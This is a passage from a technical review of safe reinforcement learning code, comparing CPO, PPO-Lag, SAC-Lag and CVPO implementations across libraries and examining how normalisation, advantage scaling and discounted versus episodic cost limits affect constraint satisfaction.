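where $A_C$ is the cost advantage. The states $s$ come from the old policy, so the estimate goes wrong if the new policy drives the robot somewhere else. The cost critic that supplies $A_C$ has errors of its own.

Achiam repeats the 2019 argument in his thesis. The experiments indicated that CPO kept the predicted cost within the limit but the measured cost was too high, so he and his colleagues suspected that the prediction was wrong. That is a reasonable inference, but a mistake in how the code computes $A_C$ could produce the same result. CPO measures the cost afresh before every update, so if an agent stays over the limit for millions of steps, the predicted reductions must repeatedly fail to occur.

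In OpenAI's results, TRPO-Lag ran on the same tasks in the same library as CPO and barely overshot the limit. The shared code therefore works well enough to enforce a limit, so the fault must lie in CPO's update, its settings or the algorithm itself. Achiam also breaks the results down by robot. Compared with plain TRPO, CPO cut the average overshoot by about 64% with the Point robot, 60% with the Car and 30% with the four-legged Doggo. Larger errors on the robot that is hardest to control would fit the explanation that CPO's approximations cause the overshoot, but they would fit unsuitable settings just as well.

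The case for the opposite view is a short passage in FSRL's README, where the maintainers credit CPO's safety in "most tasks" to "appropriate hyper-parameters and our implementation". They report no costs, task names or comparison runs. Even if they are right, the passage doesn't show whether better code or better settings made the difference. FSRL's default tasks come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, so "most tasks" may mostly mean tasks that OpenAI didn't use.

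Results from four libraries on the same four navigation tasks (Goal and Button at level 1, each with the Point and Car robots) are more informative. The table gives the mean cost as a multiple of the limit. The first three rows come from Ji and colleagues' comparison and the last from OmniSafe's benchmark.

| Library | CPO | TRPO-Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| safety-starter-agents | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 2.5 | 0.8 |
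| SafePO | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| OmniSafe | 1.5 | 1.2 |

CPO exceeded the limit in every library, by more than TRPO-Lag did, and on each of the four tasks, so OpenAI's code is unlikely to be the cause. But the size of the overshoot varies a lot across libraries and is largest in OpenAI's code, so the implementation or its settings probably made the 2019 result worse.

SafePO and OmniSafe don't count as two independent confirmations, because they share authors and appear to share data. On all six velocity tasks, the Safety-Gymnasium paper's cost for plain PPO equals the cost in OmniSafe's benchmark divided by 25. On Ant, for instance, the figures are 38.33 and 958.13. PPO's cost varied by 134 between those runs, so a match this exact almost certainly means that both tables contain the same runs. The CPO figures on the navigation tasks differ, however.

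Results on the velocity tasks favour FSRL's side. CPO stayed under the limit on all six tasks in SafePO and OmniSafe, but OpenAI's version, as Ji and colleagues ran it, exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d. The algorithm can evidently meet the limit on those three tasks.

Both explanations seem partly right. CPO with default settings overshoots on navigation tasks regardless of who writes the code, and OpenAI's version overshoots more than necessary. FSRL's maintainers claim that tuned settings remove the overshoot on these tasks, but nobody in this dispute has published an experiment that tests this.

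Several experiments would help to separate the explanations:

- Give two CPO implementations the same network weights and the same stored batch of experience, and compare the resulting updates. Any difference beyond rounding is a difference in code. SafePO logs the quantities to compare, including the two multipliers that CPO solves for, one for the limit on policy change and one for the cost limit.
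- Record the predicted cost and then the measured cost for each update, and repeat the run with a smaller limit on policy change and larger batches. Approximation errors should shrink, since the bound on CPO's overshoot falls with the square root of that limit. Most coding errors would not.
- Run OpenAI's code with FSRL's settings, and FSRL's code with OpenAI's, on the same tasks. If the overshoot follows the settings, the code is probably fine. If all four combinations overshoot, the algorithm is the likely cause.
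- Run the 2019 code on the tasks from the 2017 CPO paper, where CPO roughly met its limits. A failure there would point to the code or its settings, because the task would no longer be an explanation.

Sharing a batch takes the least compute of these checks and needs no training, but it can't detect an error that both implementations contain. Swapping settings takes the most compute, at four sets of training runs per task, but it is the only check that tests FSRL's claim directly.

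### A procedure for a new implementation

A group that has written its own PPO-Lag or ported one to a new framework can apply the same logic before trusting any comparison. The order of the steps matters because an error in an early step affects every later one.

1. Choose a reference implementation by different authors and copy its settings, including the network size, the number of timesteps per update and the batch size. Ji and colleagues found that batch size alone had a significant influence on PPO-Lag's performance on the Ant velocity task, where 128 worked best.
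2. Install the same task version for both, and run one fixed policy through each program without any learning. The mean return, episodic cost and episode length should match. If they don't, the simulator, the wrapper or the logger differs, and no amount of training will reveal which.
3. Pass the same stored batch through both update functions and compare the advantages and the updated weights. In different frameworks these should still match closely if the starting weights and the order of the data are the same.
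4. Train the unconstrained learner in both, for the same number of timesteps and with several seeds. Compare cost as well as return, even though the learner ignores cost, because this tests the cost logging on agents that break the rules constantly.
5. Add the safety method and repeat the runs. Compare the curves for return, cost and λ over the whole of training, since two runs can end at the same cost after very different histories.

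If step 4 succeeds and step 5 fails, the error is in the safety code, which is usually short. If step 4 fails, the safe algorithm's results can't be interpreted yet.

How much the check can find depends on the tasks. Tomilin and colleagues compared CRAX's PPO-Lag with OmniSafe's on the Ant velocity task alone. Every on-policy safe algorithm in OmniSafe's benchmark kept its mean cost under the limit on that task, so it is a poor test of how an implementation behaves when the constraint is hard to meet. A better set would include a navigation task such as PointGoal1 or CarButton1, along with Swimmer or HalfCheetah, where the plain learners disagreed most.

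The group should also decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of agreement when runs vary as much as these do. On Walker2d, PPO's return is 3,806 in OmniSafe and 3,748 in Tianshou. If the ten evaluations were independent runs, which is an optimistic assumption because several may share a seed, the standard error of the difference would be about 760. The two implementations could then differ by around 1,500, or 40% of the return, without the comparison detecting it. On Ant, OmniSafe's lead of about 2,500 over Stable-Baselines3 is nearly eight standard errors under the same assumption, so those two versions do perform differently with their respective settings. A group should choose its number of seeds based on the smallest difference it wants to detect. If it plans to claim a 10% improvement over PPO-Lag, it needs a check that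 can detect a 10% error in its own PPO-Lag.

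## Code details of PPO and TRPO that carry into the safe versions

Code-level details are choices in the code, such as normalising observations, that the published description of PPO omits or barely mentions. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag inherit these details from PPO and TRPO, and some have new effects once the agent must also limit a cost.

### What two large studies measured

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked how much of PPO's lead over TRPO came from code details. They found nine in OpenAI Baselines, the repository with OpenAI's own PPO code, but had enough compute to test only four in full: value-loss clipping, reward scaling, weight initialisation and learning-rate decay. They trained agents on the Humanoid and Walker2d tasks with all 16 on-off combinations, choosing the best learning rate for each and running five seeds. Reward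 scaling, initialisation and learning-rate decay each had a large effect, unlike value-loss clipping, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest return.

They then ran PPO and TRPO with and without these code details. The table gives mean returns over at least 80 agents.

| Task | Bare PPO | PPO with details | Bare TRPO | TRPO with details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d | 2,735 | 3,292 | 2,791 | 3,050 |
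| Hopper | 2,142 | 2,513 | 2,043 | 2,466 |
| Humanoid | 674 | 806 | 586 | 1,030 |

The code details raised PPO's return by 17% to 20% on every task. They raised TRPO's by 9% on Walker2d, 21% on Hopper and 76% on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the details matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. The Hopper results fit that conclusion well, but the Humanoid results don't quite, because TRPO with the details beat PPO with them by 224 in return, while PPO gained only 132 from having them. Some of TRPO's lead may come from tuning, since the group searched over combinations of details for TRPO but copied PPO's from Baselines.

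The group also removed the clip from PPO and kept the other details. This version scored 831 on Humanoid, slightly more than standard PPO, and fell between bare and standard PPO on the other two tasks. The search picked policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than standard PPO's, which probably kept the new policy close to the old one without a clip.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, built a single program with more than 50 such choices as options and trained over 250,000 agents on five locomotion tasks. In each experiment they varied a group of related choices at random and left the rest near Baselines' defaults. They judged a setting by the 95th percentile score among all the configurations that used it, roughly what a researcher would get from the best of 20 random tries. Each score was the average return over all of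 training, which favours settings that learn quickly. The runs lasted only 1 or 2 million timesteps, against 10 million or more in most safe benchmarks.

Neither study had a cost to limit, so their results indicate how well a base learner learns but don't directly measure whether PPO-Lag built on it will stay under the cost limit of 25. The nearest thing to a direct measurement comes from CRAX, where PPO-Lag's return on one task tripled with a clipping parameter of 0.1. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found 0.2 and 0.3 reasonable on all their tasks and 0.1 better on some, so it isn't surprising that 0.1 helped, but the size of the gain is.

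*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a later guide to PPO's code, comes with source code and logged experiments. It reports that OpenAI restructured the Baselines code several times and that the changes could produce results that differ from the original paper's. This complicates any attempt to copy "the Baselines version". CleanRL, a library of single-file implementations, takes a list of nine details for continuous control from the guide, and only four of them are on Engstrom and colleagues' list of nine. Two papers that both claim to use "the standard PPO tricks" may therefore mean different sets of details.

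### Observations, rewards and critics

Observation normalisation subtracts the running mean of each observation component and divides by its running standard deviation. Baselines then clips the result, usually at ±10. Andrychowicz and colleagues found normalisation crucial on every task except Hopper, but little evidence that clipping helps. In a safe algorithm the same observations feed the policy, the reward critic and the cost critic, so a badly scaled input can harm all three. Ray and colleagues designed Safety Gym's observations to stay small, but later found that some components still took large values and suggested shifting and scaling them.

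Normalisation could also hide how close a hazard is. Suppose a lidar reading is nearly always close to 0, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Readings of 0.6 and 0.8 normalise to 11.6 and 15.6, and clipping at 10 makes them identical, so the policy cannot tell which hazard is closer. Nobody in these studies tested for this, but a histogram of the clipped inputs would show it.

The running statistics used to normalise observations are part of the policy, and OmniSafe saves them in the same file as the network when normalisation is on. An evaluation script that loads only the network would feed it inputs on the wrong scale, so the measured return and cost would be those of a different policy.

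Reward normalisation in Baselines divides each reward by the standard deviation $s$ of a running discounted sum, $R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t$. If the code rescales reward this way and leaves cost alone, the Lagrangian objective becomes

$$\frac{J_R}{s} - \lambda\,(J_C - d) = \frac{1}{s}\Big[J_R - s\lambda\,(J_C - d)\Big].$$

When code divides rewards by $s$ but leaves costs unscaled, a λ of 1 is equivalent to a λ of $s$ in code that uses raw rewards. Because $s$ changes as the agent earns more reward, the effective penalty on cost can change even while the logged λ stays constant. OmniSafe has separate switches for normalising reward and cost, and a paper needs to report both settings. The rule that updates λ still needs the raw episodic cost, because the limit applies to raw cost.

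A related trick normalises the value network's targets. Andrychowicz and colleagues found it crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but harmful on Walker2d, where Engstrom and colleagues had seen reward scaling help. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their own experiments had value-loss clipping switched off. If so, the effect of adding one detail depends on which others are on, and a group can't predict it from a published ablation alone.

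Value-loss clipping limits how far the value network's predictions move in one update. Baselines computes the squared error of the new prediction, both as it is and held within $\epsilon$ of the old one, and trains on the larger error. Once a prediction has moved $\epsilon$ towards its target, the clipped error is larger and has no gradient, so that prediction mostly stops learning until the next update. This could make a cost critic slow to learn. A policy that incurs a cost of 25 in 1,000 steps has a discounted future cost of about 0.025 / (1 − 0.99), or 2.5. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a critic that starts at 0 would need about 13 updates to reach that value. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the clipping hurt return at every threshold they tried, so a group that adds cost to a Baselines-style PPO has little reason to keep it.

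### Initial weights, step sizes and networks

Baselines initialises the weights with orthogonal matrices, with scales that vary by layer. The scale of the policy's last layer seems to matter most. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend making that layer's weights 100 times smaller, so that the first actions centre on zero whatever the observation, and report that smaller weights there raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. They also found that an initial standard deviation of 0.5 for the actions worked best on every task except Hopper.

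In a safe algorithm, the initial policy also generates the first cost measurements, which affect the first updates to λ and count towards the cost rate over training. Large random actions may send a robot through hazards before it has learned anything. Action noise also affects cost at the end of training. OmniSafe can shrink the noise on a fixed schedule, which makes a robot less likely to enter a hazard by accident. If only one method in a comparison uses the schedule, a lower final cost for that method may come from the reduced noise rather than from how it handles the constraint.

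Learning-rate decay makes the policy's updates smaller towards the end of training. Engstrom and colleagues found it important. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a linear decay to zero helped on four of five tasks, but only slightly except on Ant, where scores rose 15%. A safe algorithm has a second learning rate, for λ, and code that decays only the policy's rate lets λ change as fast as before while the policy can barely respond. If a run is slightly over the limit when the policy's learning rate reaches zero, it will stay over the limit while λ keeps rising.

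Early stopping ends an epoch's updates when the policy has moved too far from the old one. PPO's clip alone doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close. All the probability ratios equal 1 at the start of an update, so clipping doesn't affect the first gradient step, and Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping bound. OmniSafe makes several passes over each batch and measures the average KL divergence from the old policy after each pass. If early stopping is enabled, it stops when the divergence exceeds a target. Each pass trains the policy and both critics together, so stopping also ends the cost critic's training for that epoch. The cost critic therefore gets the least training in the epochs when the policy changes fastest. OmniSafe logs the number of completed passes as Train/StopIter, and if this is often 1 in a run, the cost critic is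 worth checking.

No single network size is best. On HalfCheetah, Andrychowicz and colleagues got the best results with 16 to 32 units per layer in the policy network and 256 in the value network. Wider value networks did no harm in any environment, but a policy network that was too narrow or too wide could greatly reduce return. They also found that tanh was the best activation function and ReLU the worst. The safe libraries use policy networks of 64 or 256 units, mostly without tuning them to the task, so network size can cause a gap between two papers' PPO-Lag results.

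Separate networks for policy and value worked better on four of the five tasks. Sharing a network would probably be riskier with a constraint, since the cost critic's errors would also change the features the policy uses. Gradient clipping raises a similar issue. Baselines clips the combined gradient of the policy and value networks, so a large error in one shrinks the step of the other. OmniSafe clips each network separately. In ordinary reinforcement learning, gradient clipping has little effect.

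### TRPO's solver and line search

TRPO replaces PPO's clip with an update along the direction $x$ that solves $Hx = g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the objective and $H$ is a matrix that describes how fast the KL divergence grows as the weights change. $H$ is too large to store, so TRPO uses conjugate gradient, an iterative solver that only needs products of $H$ with vectors. Engstrom and colleagues ran 10 iterations, estimated $H$ from a tenth of the batch, and added 0.1 to its diagonal (damping) to keep the solution stable. A line search then tries the full step and shrinks it, up to 10 times, until the new policy stays within the KL limit and improves the objective.

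The group kept the solver settings fixed and tuned only the KL limit. For bare TRPO, the best limit was 0.04 on Walker2d, 0.07 on Humanoid and 0.13 on Hopper.

TRPO-Lag passes the combined reward and cost advantage through the same solver, so its line search can accept a step that raises cost if the gain in reward outweighs it at the current λ. CPO solves a second system for the cost gradient, so too few solver iterations or heavy damping distort its update in two places. Its line search also checks the predicted cost. If no step passes the search, the policy stays unchanged, even if it was over the cost limit. The bound on CPO's overshoot grows with the square root of the KL limit, so raising that limit from 0.04 to 0.13 loosens the bound by a factor of about 1.8.

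### Which libraries use which details

The table compares PPO in Baselines, as Engstrom and colleagues describe it, with two of the safe libraries.

| Detail | Baselines | safety-starter-agents | OmniSafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation normalisation | yes | no | switch |
| Reward normalisation | yes | no | switch |
| Value-loss clipping | yes | no | no |
| Early stopping on KL | not listed | yes | switch |

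The entries for safety-starter-agents come from SourcePulse. A switch means that the choice is set in the configuration, so "we used OmniSafe's PPO-Lag" doesn't specify three of the four rows. SafePO normalises observations. For FSRL, a reader has to check both Tianshou's code and the saved configuration for these choices.

### Rescaling the reward and cost advantages

Many PPO implementations also normalise advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, a step that Stable-Baselines3 lists among the changes OpenAI didn't document. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that doing this in each minibatch made little difference to return. That makes sense when reward is the only signal, because dividing by a constant only changes the size of the gradient, and Adam mostly undoes such changes. With both reward and cost signals, the code can rescale one and not the other,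 which changes the balance between them.

Suppose the reward advantages have a standard deviation of 2 and the cost advantages 0.1. The table shows the size of each term at λ = 1 and the λ at which cost has as much influence as reward. The last column is based on λ starting near 0 and rising by 0.035 per epoch, which is roughly what SafePO's Adam rule would do while cost stays well over the limit.

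| Rescaled | Reward term | Cost term at λ = 1 | λ for equal influence | Epochs to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 571 |
| reward only | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 286 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 29 |

Without rescaling, the cost term is one-twentieth the size of the reward term, and λ would not reach 20 within the 500 epochs of OmniSafe's benchmark script.

OmniSafe belongs in the middle row. Its buffer, which stores the epoch's experience, has a switch for each advantage. With both switches on, the code centres the reward advantages and divides them by their standard deviation, but it only centres the cost advantages. A comment in the same function describes the two treatments as the same trick, so a reader who trusted it would expect the bottom row and be wrong about λ by a factor of ten. These lines are from the development version and are worth checking in the installed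 release. OmniSafe's PPO-Lag then combines the two advantages with the same formula as SafePO, whose division by 1 + λ does not change their relative weight.

There are two decent reasons not to divide the cost advantages by their standard deviation. CPO compares its predicted cost with a limit in raw units, and dividing would make that prediction wrong. And when a policy almost never incurs cost, its cost advantages are tiny and mostly critic error, so dividing would amplify that noise to the size of the reward signal. The drawback is that λ values are not directly comparable between implementations. In this example, λ = 1 in OmniSafe's scaling is equivalent to 2 in code that rescales nothing and 0.1 in code that rescales both.

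An automatic rule can still find a suitable λ under any of the three treatments, but it takes longer under some, and the agent may break the limit in the meantime. A fixed λ doesn't carry over from one treatment to another, so the values that Spoor and colleagues found in their sweep apply only with their rescaling of the cost gradient.

Printing the standard deviations of the reward advantage and of λ times the cost advantage, just before the line that combines them, shows how another library scales the two terms. Logging both throughout training adds almost no overhead, and they are a better measure than λ of how strongly the cost constraint affects the policy update.

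### Separating the safety method from its base learner

A better base learner can make a safety method look better. It finds the goal sooner and steers more precisely, so it can earn more return at the same cost. Ray and colleagues applied the same Lagrangian approach to PPO and TRPO. On the Point robot's tasks, TRPO-Lag earned 0.565 of plain PPO's return and PPO-Lag 0.348, and TRPO-Lag also exceeded the cost limit by less. Plain TRPO earned 44% more than plain PPO on those tasks, which probably explains much of the gap. However, a better base learner doesn't always lead to a higher return once the constraint is added. With the Car robot, plain TRPO earned 16% more than plain PPO, but TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag earned almost the same, at 0.374 and 0.373 of plain PPO's return.

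The same thing can happen within PPO when a paper builds its new method on code that includes all the implementation details but takes PPO-Lag from code that lacks them. In the invented example below, all four versions meet the cost limit.

| Base learner | PPO-Lag | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO without the details | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| PPO with the details | 12.0 | 12.5 |

A paper that reports only the top-left and bottom-right cells can claim a 25% improvement, although the new safety mechanism adds only about 5% to return in either row. The rest comes from the code details of the base learner. The 20% figure for those details is invented, but it is about what Engstrom and colleagues measured for PPO.

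The remedy is to run both safety methods with and without the code details, as Engstrom and colleagues did for PPO and TRPO, and to compare the methods only when they use the same details. Running plain PPO both ways also shows how much the details improved the base learner before any constraint was added. The paper should report all four results, because summary measures can hide differences. Engstrom and colleagues' measures keep only the larger of the two gaps between algorithms and the larger of the two gaps from adding the details, which hides how little PPO gained from the details on Humanoid.

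Each cell also needs its own tuning with the same budget, particularly for λ, because reward normalisation changes the effect of a given λ. A baseline that keeps its old λ settings after the reward scale changes may do worse for that reason alone.

OmniSafe makes it fairly easy to test the same safety method on different base learners, because it keeps its Lagrange multiplier in a separate module and has versions for TRPO, PPO, natural policy gradient and three off-policy learners. Researchers still have to compare the preset files, because two methods from one library can differ unintentionally in observation normalisation or early stopping. If a new method only works on SAC, the right baseline is SAC-Lag with the same network and normalisation settings, and PPO-Lag can appear beside it for reference.

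## Estimating cost and comparing it with the limit

A safe reinforcement learning algorithm uses the cost signal to estimate how much cost each action leads to, for the policy update, and to compute a single figure to compare with the limit. Code often computes these two quantities in different units, and mixing them up can turn a limit of 25 into one of 250 without raising an error.

### The cost critic

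An action may cause a collision many steps later, so the cost of a single timestep, $c_t$, can't show whether the action was a bad one. The cost critic is a network that predicts the discounted future cost from a state,

$$V_C(s) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[c_t + \gamma_c c_{t+1} + \gamma_c^2 c_{t+2} + \dots \,\big|\, s_t = s\big],$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its size and one 500 steps ahead for 0.7%.

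The simplest training target for the critic is $c_t + \gamma_c V_C(s_{t+1})$, the cost of this step plus the critic's own prediction for the next state. The gap between this target and the current prediction is

$$\delta_t = c_t + \gamma_c V_C(s_{t+1}) - V_C(s_t).$$

Suppose the critic predicts 2.0 for the current state and 2.4 for the next, and the step has a cost of 0. Then $\delta_t$ = 0.99 × 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.376. The robot has moved to a riskier state, so the update should make that action less likely.

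Most on-policy code goes further and uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the later gaps with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_C = \delta_t + (\gamma_c \ell)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma_c \ell)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

A small $\ell$ relies more on the critic, while an $\ell$ near 1 relies more on the sampled costs, which are noisier but aren't affected by the critic's errors. The critic then trains towards $\hat{A}_C + V_C(s_t)$. Libraries usually call $\ell$ "lambda", but it is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier.

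OmniSafe's documentation for PPO-Lag lists separate settings for cost, `cost_gamma` and `lam_c`, alongside those for reward. FSRL uses a single discount factor for both signals, 0.99 by default, so raising it to give future costs more weight also gives future rewards more weight.

Off-policy methods instead use a Q-network, $Q_C(s,a)$, to predict discounted future cost from a state and an action. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) builds on a version of SAC-Lag that has two Q-networks for reward but only one for cost. SAC uses the smaller of its two reward predictions because a policy trained against a single network drifts towards actions whose reward the network overestimates. For cost, underestimation is the dangerous error, and code that took the minimum of two cost predictions would favour the one that makes an action look safer.

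Some implementations train one critic on the combined signal $r - \lambda c$ to avoid a second network. The critic's target then changes whenever λ does. For a state with a discounted future cost of 2.5, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the correct combined value by 1.25, even with the same policy and simulator, and the advantages are unreliable until the critic adjusts. CPO also needs a separate cost prediction, which a combined critic doesn't provide. Separate reward and cost critics avoid both problems because the code applies λ after the prediction.

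One compromise is a single network with two outputs, one for reward value and one for cost value, but their scales can differ greatly. An agent that earns 3 reward per step has a discounted reward value of about 300, while a policy exactly at the usual cost limit has a discounted cost value of 2.5. Unless the code rescales the two losses, errors in the reward prediction will dominate the training of the shared layers.

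### Discounted cost and episodic cost

The CMDP theory behind CPO limits the discounted cost, while papers report the undiscounted episodic cost. For a policy that averages 0.025 cost per step over a 1,000-step episode, the two are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.025 = 25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.99^t \times 0.025 \approx 2.5 .$$

Code that limits the discounted sum to 25 therefore allows a cost of about 0.25 per step, or 250 per episode. The robot could spend a quarter of its time in hazards and still satisfy the constraint as coded.

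When cost accrues at a steady rate over $T$ steps, the episodic cost is $T(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^T)$ times the discounted cost. The table applies this factor to 1,000-step episodes.

| Discount factor | Discounted cost of a policy at 25 per episode | Episodic cost allowed if code holds the discounted cost to 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | no effective limit |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 0.995 | 5.0 | 126 |
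| 0.999 | 15.8 | 40 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit has no effect, because even a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted cost of only 10.

The factor is correct only when costs occur at a steady rate. The discounted cost is 22.2 if all 25 costs fall in the first 25 steps, but about 0.001 if they fall in the last 25. So no single conversion can make a discounted limit equivalent to an episodic one for every policy, though assuming a steady rate is reasonable for tasks like Goal, where the robot can meet a hazard at any time.

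Measurements on real tasks show that an unconverted limit can fail badly. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reports the episodic cost of agents trained with MPO, an off-policy algorithm that ignores cost here, and the discounted cost of agents trained with plain SAC. Because the two costs come from different agents, their ratio is only a rough guide.

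| Task | Episodic cost (MPO) | Discounted cost at 0.99 (SAC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 979 | 80.1 |
| Hopper | 410 | 36.7 |
| Ant | 254 | 38.4 |
| CarButton | 250 | 10.6 |
| PointGoal | 56.5 | 4.2 |
| PointPush | 36.3 | 4.8 |

On the last three tasks, an agent that ignores cost exceeds an episodic limit of 25, but its discounted cost is well below 25. A safe algorithm that applied the limit to discounted cost would have no violation to correct on these tasks, so its λ could stay at zero for the whole run.

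### Which estimate each algorithm holds to the limit

In OmniSafe's PPO-Lag, the update function passes a value called `ep_costs` to the rule that changes λ, and trains the policy on cost advantages from the critic. The documentation doesn't say whether `ep_costs` is discounted, but the benchmark results strongly suggest that it isn't. PPO-Lag finished with a cost of 25.80 on PointGoal1, which would be unlikely if the code were holding a discounted sum to the limit of 25.

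PPO-Lag therefore takes its gradient from discounted cost and its constraint from episodic cost, so it does not strictly optimize the Lagrangian of either problem. In practice this does limited harm, because λ keeps rising until the measured episodic cost comes down, whatever units the advantages have. Most PPO code also weights all timesteps equally in the update rather than discounting later ones, so hazards late in the episode still count. However, an action that leads to a collision 500 steps later receives almost no penalty for it. Raising `cost_gamma` to 0.999 would fix that, but it would make the cost advantages noisier and change their size, which changes the effect of a given λ.

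The units matter more in CPO, because it predicts the next policy's cost by adding a multiple of the mean cost advantage to the current cost. The published multiplier, $1/(1-\gamma)$, assumes discounted cost and equals 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If code uses the measured episodic cost instead, the multiplier should be roughly the episode length, 1,000 steps.

Suppose the measured cost is 30 and the limit is 25. With the multiplier at 1,000, the update needs to lower the mean cost advantage by 0.005 to remove the excess. With the multiplier left at 100, the required reduction appears to be 0.05. If the cost advantages have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the KL limit is 0.01, a single update can shift the mean by at most about 0.014. The correctly scaled code can therefore fix the violation and still optimize reward, while the mis-scaled code treats the constraint as impossible to satisfy in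 one update and uses the step only to reduce cost.

Below the limit, the error has the opposite effect. At a cost of 20, the mis-scaled code would allow the mean advantage to rise by 0.05, which no single update can reach, so the constraint would have no effect until the policy had already crossed the limit. Cost would then oscillate around 25. An error of this kind would fit the FSRL maintainers' claim that OpenAI's code causes CPO's overshoot, though it is only one possible explanation. A reader can check a CPO implementation for this error by finding the line that subtracts the limit and seeing which multiplier goes with it.

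**SAC-Lag.** Liu and colleagues write the loss for the multiplier as

$$J_\lambda = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[d - Q_C(s, \pi(s))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a batch of states from stored experience. Minimising this loss raises λ when the average predicted cost exceeds $d$. Since $Q_C$ is discounted at 0.99 and $d$ is 25, the formula as printed allows about 250 per episode. The average is also over a different set of states from the constraint it is meant to enforce. That constraint concerns the start of an episode, but the batch contains states from every stage, many of them collected by older policies.

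Their results don't match the formula, however. The table shows mean episodic cost on PointGoal1 under three limits.

| Method | Limit 5 | Limit 15 | Limit 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC-Lag | 5.1 | 11.7 | 21.3 |
| TD3-Lag | 4.1 | 15.8 | 24.1 |
| CVPO | 7.3 | 17.8 | 24.9 |

The Lagrangian baselines' measured costs follow the limit. If the baselines had held discounted cost to 15 or 25, the constraint would hardly have mattered on this task, and both columns should show about 50, the cost agents incur when they ignore the constraint. The SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag baselines come from OmniSafe, whose code probably compares measured episodic cost with the limit. A reader who implemented SAC-Lag from the printed formula would get a much looser constraint than the one in the results. A cost critic that greatly overestimates cost could also explain the figures, but it would have to overestimate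 by a similar factor for all three limits.

Liu and colleagues correct for critic error in part of their method, which pushes the policy towards nearby actions with lower predicted cost. They subtract from each prediction the gap between the critic's batch average and the discounted cost measured in the current epoch. They call this a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different remaining episode lengths. They leave the correction out of the loss for λ.

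In FSRL's Lagrangian methods, which update λ from fresh episodes, critic errors affect only the gradient, though each update then needs enough new episodes.

**CVPO.** Constrained Variational Policy Optimization is an off-policy method that works in two steps. It first finds a better distribution over sampled actions, subject to a limit on average $Q_C$, and then fits the policy network to that distribution. The limit applies inside the optimisation, to a discounted prediction, so the code has to convert it. FSRL's CVPO class requires the maximum episode length as an argument, which the documentation says is "for computing the step-wise qc threshold". The conversion that these inputs suggest is the steady-rate one,

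$$d_Q = \frac{d}{T}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma},$$

which turns 25 into about 2.5 for 1,000 steps at 0.99. This formula is an inference from the arguments, so a user should print the threshold before relying on it. The CVPO row in the table above supports it. Liu and colleagues ran FSRL's implementation and got 24.9 at a limit of 25, whereas a threshold of 25 on $Q_C$ would have had no effect and one of 0.025 would have brought cost close to zero.

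The conversion requires the correct episode length. If 500 is entered for a 1,000-step task, the threshold becomes 5.0, and the policy may incur a cost of about 50 per episode.

| Algorithm and source | Estimate compared with the limit | Steady episodic cost allowed at a limit of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-Lag, OmniSafe | measured episodic cost | 25 |
| CPO, as published | discounted cost plus its predicted change | 250 |
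| SAC-Lag, formula in Liu and colleagues | average discounted $Q_C$ | 250 |
| SAC-Lag, FSRL | measured cost of fresh episodes | 25 |
| CVPO, FSRL | average discounted $Q_C$, with a converted threshold | 25 |

### The per-step threshold d(1 − γ)

Some methods apply the limit to single timesteps, which requires another conversion. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced SafeRL-Kit in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, where they show that a policy whose expected cost is at most $(1-\gamma)d$ at every step also satisfies the budget $d$, because the discounted sum of a constant $(1-\gamma)d$ over an endless episode is $d$. They call this budget the "episodic constraint" but define it as a discounted sum. For an undiscounted budget over $T$ steps, the matching per-step threshold is $d/T$.

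Milosevic and colleagues use $d(1-\gamma)$ to convert Safety-Gymnasium's limit into a per-step threshold for their own method. Their algorithms multiply both the reward and the discount factor by a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the violation gets larger, so reward after an unsafe step counts for less. With $d = 25$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 0.25 per step, or 250 per episode. This conversion applies to a discounted budget, but the benchmark's limit of 25 is undiscounted and corresponds to a threshold of 0.025 per step.

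Using the looser threshold probably made little difference to the paper's results, because a cost of 1 exceeds both thresholds and a cost of 0 exceeds neither. If the violation is the excess over the threshold, an unsafe step scores 0.75 or 0.975, and a slightly stronger penalty would make up the difference. The paper's pseudocode doesn't contain the threshold. The paper also judges feasibility by comparing measured episodic cost with 25, so the looser figure can't make an unsafe policy look safe. One of its two algorithms, VT-MPO, ended with costs between 0.2 and 1.6 on the four velocity tasks and 303 on CarButton, so its costs don't seem to settle at either 25 or 250.

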